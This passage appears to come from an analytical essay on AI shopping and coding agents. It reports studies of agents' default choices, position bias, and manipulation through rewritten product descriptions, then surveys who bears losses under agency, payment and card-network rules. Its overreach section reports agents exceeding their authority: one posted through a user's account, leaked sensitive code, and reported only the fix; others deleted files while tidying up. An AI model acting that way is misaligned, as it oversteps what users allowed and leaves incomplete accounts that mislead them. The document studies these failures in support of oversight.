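An agent that lacks information and doesn't ask has to rely on its own defaults. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied these defaults in a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. The prompt said that the customer had no particular requirements and told the agent to choose something for a typical person.

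When the prompt was vague, Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25 per cent of the time. Two customers who use the same words and sign the same mandate could therefore get different watches because they use different agents. When the prompt specified a budget, colour or brand, these models made almost no mistakes.

Allouah and colleagues also shuffled the products at random to measure the effect of their position on the page. If the eight products were identical, each should have a 12.5 per cent chance. The estimated effects imply the following chances instead:

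| Model | Most favoured position | Chance | Least favoured position | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's position bias switched from the bottom row to the top. A similar update during a 30-day mandate could get a user a different product, even though what they wanted hadn't changed.

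Sellers can take advantage of these defaults. Allouah and colleagues had another AI system rewrite product descriptions to appeal to shopping agents. A single rewrite significantly increased the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments. The mandate would not have prevented this, because it still permits the seller, the price and the product.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports similar experiments with 17 models and more than 80,000 trials. A higher rating made o4 Mini 81.2 percentage points more likely to choose a product, and a lower price made Llama 4 Maverick 93.2 points more likely to do so. Ratings and prices influenced the models much more than they influence people. This matters because customer ratings are often a poor guide to a product's quality. A parent who mentioned neither price nor ratings might get the cheapest racket from one agent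 and the top-rated one from another.

AI companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so these effect sizes shouldn't be applied to current agents. The prompt in Allouah and colleagues' main experiments also described no particular customer, so the results can show what influenced a choice but can't be used to calculate p, the chance that the choice would have suited a given user.

### Doing more than the user asked

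Agents can also take actions that the user never requested. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compares what a coding agent did with the user's "effective mandate", meaning the actions a reasonable user would think they had authorised. This mandate is much like the implied terms of a contract. The audit gives one score for how far the agent exceeded the mandate and another for the consequences, such as whether anyone can reverse them.

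The effective mandate can be much narrower than the credential, as in Luitel's shirt example. An agent can therefore exceed the authority its user gave it in words and still pass all of a verifier's checks.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. In one, an agent helping a user with a compilation error could consult a forum but had no authority to post there. It posted a reply through the user's account anyway. When Zhang and colleagues recreated the case in a sandbox, an agent published sensitive code in its reply and then reported the correct fix. A test that checked only the fix would have counted this as a success.

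Zhang and colleagues expanded the cases into 286 tasks and ran four models in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs, with rates between 10.5 and 26.6 per cent across combinations. Because the tasks were built around situations in which agents had already failed, this result does not support the paper's conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorised. On the other hand, the graders checked only for the specific overreach listed for each task, so they may have missed others.

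Greater reasoning effort made almost no difference to the rate of overreach (19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort). In matched tasks, ordinary pressures in the agent's instructions or surroundings led to overreach in 23.5 per cent of runs, compared with 17.6 per cent for instructions planted by an attacker. Defences against prompt injection would not catch overreach caused by ordinary pressures.

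Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that didn't. The difference persists after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. Zhang and colleagues didn't randomly assign agents to ask, so the difference may partly reflect the situations in which agents choose to ask. The simulated user also refused every time an agent proposed exceeding its authority, whereas real users may approve out of habit.

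People don't always agree on what counts as overreach. Three computer-science students labelled Pochampally's scenarios. When the instruction requested the proposed action, 80.6 per cent of their votes were for going ahead. When the instruction was narrower, such as a request to review a calendar when the proposed action was to move a meeting, 52.8 per cent of their votes were still for going ahead. The models were much stricter, and the share of trials in which they chose to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the instruction was narrower.

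A request to tidy up is even harder, because it permits some deletion without specifying what. *Overeager Coding Agents* describes four coding agents that received the same tidy-up prompt. Each kept a different set of files, and three of the four destroyed an old configuration file.

Permissions for broad categories of action don't precisely separate what the user needs from overreach either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervise an agent through a scripted day. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions are necessary for the day's goals, and seven go beyond them, such as calling the airport when nobody asked it to. Spending money, sending information and deleting things each include both kinds of action, so a rule for the whole category either allows some overreach or blocks something the user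 needs. Only access to private data is all overreach, such as reading bank activity to help with a travel budget, so the user could forbid that category without interfering with the day's goals.

Matt Robb's keyboard sale differs from the forum case because his "always allow" permission covered Muse's disclosure of his address. The forum user could have prevented the unwanted reply by giving the agent a read-only account, which would still have let it find the fix. Withholding the address altogether wouldn't have worked for Robb, because his buyer had to collect the keyboard.

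## Who has to check the agent's authority and who bears the loss

When an agent makes a bad purchase that its credential allows, someone has to bear the loss. Suppose the $285 adult racket and balls were sold as final sale, so Tennis Warehouse won't take them back. The parent wants a refund, the shop wants to keep its money, and the card issuer (the bank that gave the parent the card) has to decide between them. Each needs different proof, and so would a court.

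| Who | What they have to decide | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | Whether to accept the order | A valid mandate that covers this cart |
| The card issuer | Whether to pay, and later whether to refund | Evidence that the customer consented to the payment |
| The parent | Whether the agent did what they asked | The request, and what the agent knew when it chose |
| A court | Who is bound by the sale, and who owes whom compensation | All of this, and the contracts between the parties |

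A signed mandate gives the shop nearly everything it needs, but it is much less useful to the parent, who doesn't dispute the limits and complains only that the racket is unsuitable. Wagner and Mushahwar's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* describes a similar customer, who asks an assistant for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair they would never have chosen. Payment disputes usually begin with whether the customer authorised the transaction, but Wagner and Mushahwar suggest that the harder question here may be whether anyone can prove what the customer authorised the agent to do.

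### Actual and apparent authority

Courts have long dealt with human agents who buy the wrong thing. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarizes US case law, and courts often cite it but don't have to follow it. It distinguishes two kinds of authority.

An agent has actual authority to take an action if it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to take that action. If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand it to mean in context.

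If the parent had sent a human assistant to buy "a racket and some balls", an assistant who knew nothing about the child could reasonably buy an adult racket, and the parent would have to pay for it. But an assistant who had read the coach's email about a ten-year-old's first lesson could not reasonably read the same request as covering an adult racket, and would probably lack actual authority to buy one. Actual authority therefore depends on more than stated intent, but not on preferences the agent had no reason to know about.

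Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes that an agent has authority, if that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. A shop that has never seen the coach's email could therefore hold the parent to the purchase. The parent could then try to recover the loss from the assistant, who had a duty to stay within the authority the parent actually gave.

A delegation credential is mainly evidence of apparent authority, because it is a statement the principal addresses to third parties. It also limits that authority, since a shop that can see a $300 limit can't reasonably believe the agent may spend $900. In Luitel's example, a user tells an agent not to buy a shirt, so the agent has no actual authority to buy it. The retailer knows only that the user approved the agent's access to the shop, and it could argue that this approval was enough to create apparent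 authority.

The argument for apparent authority is weaker if the agent's company, rather than the user, signs the mandate, as AP2 permits. An agent can't create apparent authority merely by claiming to have authority. The shop would have to point to something the user did, such as enrolling a card with that company.

### Whether software can be an agent in law

Under the Restatement, only a person can be an agent, and a "person" is a human being, an organisation or another entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. According to its commentary, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it and cannot be an agent or a principal. If the program malfunctions in a way nobody expected, the user's legal position is the same as if any other equipment had malfunctioned.

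If the law treats an AI agent as a tool, a bad purchase by the agent resembles a typing error. A court would not consider whether the agent reasonably understood the request, because a tool has no understanding.

The test for actual authority depends on what the agent believes, which makes it awkward to apply to a program that reads a coach's email and picks one racket out of fifty. A court could instead ask what a competent human assistant would have understood from the same messages. The rest of agency law is harder to apply because it assumes an agent who owes the principal loyalty and care and can pay compensation, and software has no money.

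A court could instead treat the company that runs the AI agent as the user's legal agent, and the software as the company's tool. The company can owe duties and pay for breaching them. Whether it has agreed to act for the user would depend on its terms and conduct, and it may well insist that it only supplies software. The company's legal status matters most when the AI agent had the information it needed but didn't use it. The user has a claim for breach of duty if the company is their legal agent, but needs another basis for a claim, such as the contract with the company, if the software is just the user's own tool.

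### Electronic agents and errors

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Despite the name, the act's official commentary treats such a program as a tool and counts its actions as those of the person using it. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or looked at the terms, so the parent can't escape the sale just by pointing out that they never saw the racket.

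UETA's drafters mostly had fixed programs in mind, but in their commentary they anticipated programs that learn and act autonomously, and invited courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. UETA is therefore a partial exception to the claim by Chargeflow, a company that sells help with payment disputes, that no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK is written for purchases by agents.

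UETA also has rules about errors, and two of them can undo a transaction:

- **A skipped check.** Suppose the parties agree on a procedure for detecting changes or errors in what they send each other. If one side follows it and the other doesn't, and the procedure would have caught the error, the side that followed it can avoid the consequences. A shop that agreed to compare hashes and didn't bother could lose a sale this way if someone had altered the order on its way to the shop.
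- **A slip with no chance to correct it.** An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent can avoid the result if that agent offered no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. An example is a customer who types 10 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page. The customer has to report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them.

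Neither rule fits the racket case well. Nothing changed in transmission, and the parent made no mistake in dealing with the shop. The parent could argue that the mistake was not mentioning the child to the AI company's electronic agent. But that agent was acting for the parent, and the approval screen gave the parent a chance to add that detail. The argument would be stronger if the shop ran the assistant and the assistant never asked for confirmation.

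Under UETA, the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake govern other errors. In US contract law, one side's mistake rarely undoes a sale unless the other side had reason to know of it or enforcing the sale would be unconscionable. Tennis Warehouse routinely sells adult rackets to adults, so it had no reason to suspect a mistake.

### Unauthorised payments and unwanted purchases

Even if the sale is binding, payment law might require the bank to refund the customer. That protection is strong if the customer never authorised the payment, but much weaker if they only regret it.

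For US debit cards, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what a customer can lose to an unauthorised transfer, sometimes to $50. A transfer counts as unauthorised only if someone else made it without actual authority and the customer did not benefit. But if the customer gave someone the means of access, such as a card and its code, and that person went beyond the customer's instructions, the customer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission.

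This exception was written with relatives and colleagues in mind, and it isn't clear how it applies to software. The parent bears the loss whether a court treats the agent like a person the parent gave access to or as a tool the parent used to make the transfer. A mandate might help a customer whose agent breaks a limit, because the customer could argue that they had given access only up to $300 and that the bank could see this. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, expects that agent payments may expose more gaps in the act.

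The Truth in Lending Act caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. Use is unauthorised only if the other person had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Because apparent authority is enough to authorise a payment, a cardholder can be liable for a purchase they had privately forbidden.

Credit card customers can also dispute a charge for goods that weren't delivered as agreed. This right depends on what was agreed with the shop, not on what the parent agreed with the agent. The shop agreed to sell an adult racket for $279 and delivered it.

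In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015 treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with their bank. If the payer denies consenting, the bank's record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove otherwise. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A signature on an open mandate could count as consent if the bank's terms recognise it, even though the payer signs before knowing the exact purchase.

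PSD2 also allows refunds of some authorised payments made through the seller, if the payer didn't agree to an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. An open mandate doesn't name an exact amount, but a user who set a limit of $300 could hardly claim that a $285 charge was unexpectedly high. This right covers only the amount, so it doesn't help a user whose agent bought a racket they didn't expect. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a regulation to replace these rules after a transition period.

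A European parent would get more help from consumer law. Under the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, people who buy most goods online can withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason, even if the shop calls it a final sale. They usually pay the return postage. The right has exceptions, including concert tickets for a fixed date. US federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases.

### The liability table in AP2

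The 2025 version of AP2 presents a table as an outline of how liability could be allocated in common disputes. AP2 calls it a guide, "not a binding contract of any kind", because each payment network sets its own liability rules. The table lists only the evidence for each dispute and doesn't name a liable party, so the last column below is an inference from that evidence.

| Dispute | AP2's key evidence | Who would probably pay |
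|---|---|---|
| The user made the purchase but later calls it fraud | The mandate the user signed | The user |
| The agent picked the wrong item and the user approved the cart | The signed cart, which shows the wrong item | The user |
| The agent picked an item that violates the signed Intent Mandate, and the user never approved the cart | The difference between the mandate and the cart | The shop or the agent's company |
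| The shop took the money and sent nothing | A valid mandate and payment, but no proof of delivery | The shop |
| A thief took over the user's account and agent | Login and signing records | Depends on whose security failed |
| An attacker altered the order on its way | Failed signature checks | Whoever accepted it despite the failed check |

In AP2's example of a wrong item, the agent selects blue shoes instead of red ones. If the user approves the cart, their signature is strong evidence for the shop, even though the agent made the original error. This result is defensible because the user had the last chance to notice the error and the shop had no reason to doubt the order. But participants in Wu and colleagues' study approved most of the unneeded requests that they had misjudged, so a rule based only on the signature would make users pay for many of their agents' mistakes.

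When the user never saw the cart, the evidence favours the user, but it doesn't settle whether the shop or the agent's company should pay. The agent broke the mandate, but the shop also received the mandate and could have noticed. AP2's aim was to hold a user, merchant or issuer accountable in the vast majority of cases, and the AI agent only if one of its crucial decisions was wrong. Since software can't pay, the loss would presumably fall on the company behind the agent, which isn't in AP2's list of accountable parties.

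The table doesn't cover the $285 racket purchase. The second row doesn't apply because the parent never approved the cart, and the third doesn't apply because the purchase didn't violate the mandate.

AP2's 2026 core specification contains no such table, but it requires whoever examines the evidence in a dispute to verify both mandates, recompute the hash of the checkout, and confirm that each receipt refers to the right mandate.

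These documents may be hard to obtain. The card network may have the Payment Mandate, but the Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods, has to come from the shop or the agent. AP2 has no automated way to request it yet. An issuer judging a complaint about a racket may therefore depend on records held by parties with a stake in the outcome.

The 2026 version should also change which disputes arise. If shops and payment companies refuse every purchase that breaks a constraint, there will be few disputes of the third kind, and most of the remaining complaints about wrong products will concern purchases that passed every check.

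### What the card networks have committed to

Card networks decide disputes between cardholders and merchants under their own rules, through a process called a chargeback, which can return the money to the customer. These rules traditionally separate payments the customer makes in person or online from payments a merchant collects under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription. FBT Gibbons' *the payment infrastructure layer*, an analysis from a US law firm, finds that agent purchases don't fit cleanly into either class, because the customer isn't taking part when the payment happens and the merchant didn't start it.

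Visa has gone furthest in writing rules. It released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). TinyFish's newsletter article *when the first agent purchase gets disputed* reports that Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". It says the rules also require that the cardholder define the payment instructions and that order confirmations be kept for 120 days. TinyFish found no dispute code for agent purchases in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides, and no category of evidence for how an agent interpreted its instructions. If this account is right, Visa has a binding rule on who is responsible but no special procedure for disputing an agent's choice.

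A second article, TinyFish's *the chargeback form has no box for this*, takes an example from lawyers at Goodwin. An agent books a flight on the right route, within budget and from an approved seller. Nobody broke a rule, but the ticket is useless because the traveller has only an hour between flights to clear customs and check in their bags again.

Mastercard told Sataua (2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*) that cardholders would have the same protections as for any other card purchase. When asked who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorised purchase, it pointed to Verifiable Intent but didn't specify who would pay if an agent went beyond its instructions.

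American Express has promised to pay for some of agents' mistakes. Luke Gebb, its head of innovation, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that if a customer asks for green shoes and the agent buys a non-refundable red pair, the company will credit the customer. He said the industry hadn't worked out how to handle errors made by neither the merchant nor the cardholder.

The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* are narrower than the shoe example suggests. They apply to US cards and registered agents, and the agent must have sent American Express the purchase intent that the customer authenticated. The purchase must deviate from that intent, and the customer must first try to return it. Claims may fail if the intent was "subjective or non-verifiable", such as "best" or "really nice". The protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges, but American Express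 describes it as a future offering and can change the terms at any time.

On 13 October 2026, American Express published Intent Intelligence, its method for capturing a customer's intent before an agent buys anything. The customer approves a record of the instructions, and the system then issues an identifier and a token that later checks can use. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the method had no live integrations at that point. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* adds that it is meant to work whichever company captures the intent. This helps adoption, but the record could then contain an agent's paraphrase of the instructions, and a claim would depend on whether the purchase deviated from that paraphrase.

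### EMVCo's shared record of intent

A shop or bank can check one purchase against a mandate without knowing what the agent has bought elsewhere. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. After three purchases of $70 at other shops, a fourth of $95 brings the total to $305, which is over the limit. The fourth shop has done nothing wrong, because it sees a valid credential and a modest order.

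EMVCo, the body that manages technical specifications for card payments, proposes "Intent Services" in a draft framework that was open for public comment until 30 September 2026. This would be a shared layer where payment companies could register, look up and update what a consumer has authorised before, during and after a purchase. EMVCo intends it to complement signed records such as Verifiable Intent, mainly for recurring purchases, running budgets and what happens after a sale. EMVCo may later develop ways to identify the agent involved and to flag that an agent made the payment.

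A shared record could also help when circumstances change. If the child borrows a racket on Friday and the parent withdraws the request, every company that consults the record would find out, including those that received the mandate earlier. And an issuer could look up the authorised intent without asking the shop or the agent's company.

The draft is a basis for possible specifications, and the card networks would still have to decide who pays. Intent Services would also hold the intent that the consumer authorised. If that intent includes only a shop and a price limit, sharing it more widely reveals nothing more about the child.

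### The $285 racket under each rule

The mandate proves that the purchase was within the limits the parent approved. It leaves open what the agent knew about the child and whether it should have asked. If the agent knew nothing, the likely results are:

| Rule | How it applies | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law, if it covers software | An adult racket was a reasonable reading of the request | The parent |
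| UETA | The purchase counts as the parent's own, and neither error rule fits | The parent |
| US payment law | The payment was authorised and the goods arrived as ordered | The parent |
| EU payment and consumer law | The bank owes no refund, but the parent can return the racket within 14 days | The parent pays the postage and the shop its handling costs |
| AP2's 2025 table | None of the six disputes matches | No answer |
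| Visa's rules, as TinyFish reports them | The cardholder is responsible | The parent |
| Mastercard's public statements | Same protections as other card purchases | Probably the parent |
| American Express' promised cover | The purchase matches the authenticated intent | The parent |

The European rule cuts the loss from $285 to $25, based on the earlier figures of $10 for postage and $15 for the shop's handling, and nobody has to establish what the parent meant. A voluntary returns policy does the same in the US.

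If the mandate instead lists only junior rackets, the adult racket breaks a constraint, and a shop that sells it anyway has failed to make a check that AP2 requires. The shop could hardly claim that it reasonably believed the agent had authority, and the parent would have a much better argument for a refund. American Express' cover should also apply, once it exists.

Suppose instead that the parent mentioned the child in the chat, but the mandate still contains only the shop and the price limit. The shop's position is as strong as before, because it never saw the chat. The parent's best claim is now against the agent's company, for ignoring what the parent said. To prove that claim, the parent needs a reliable copy of the conversation.
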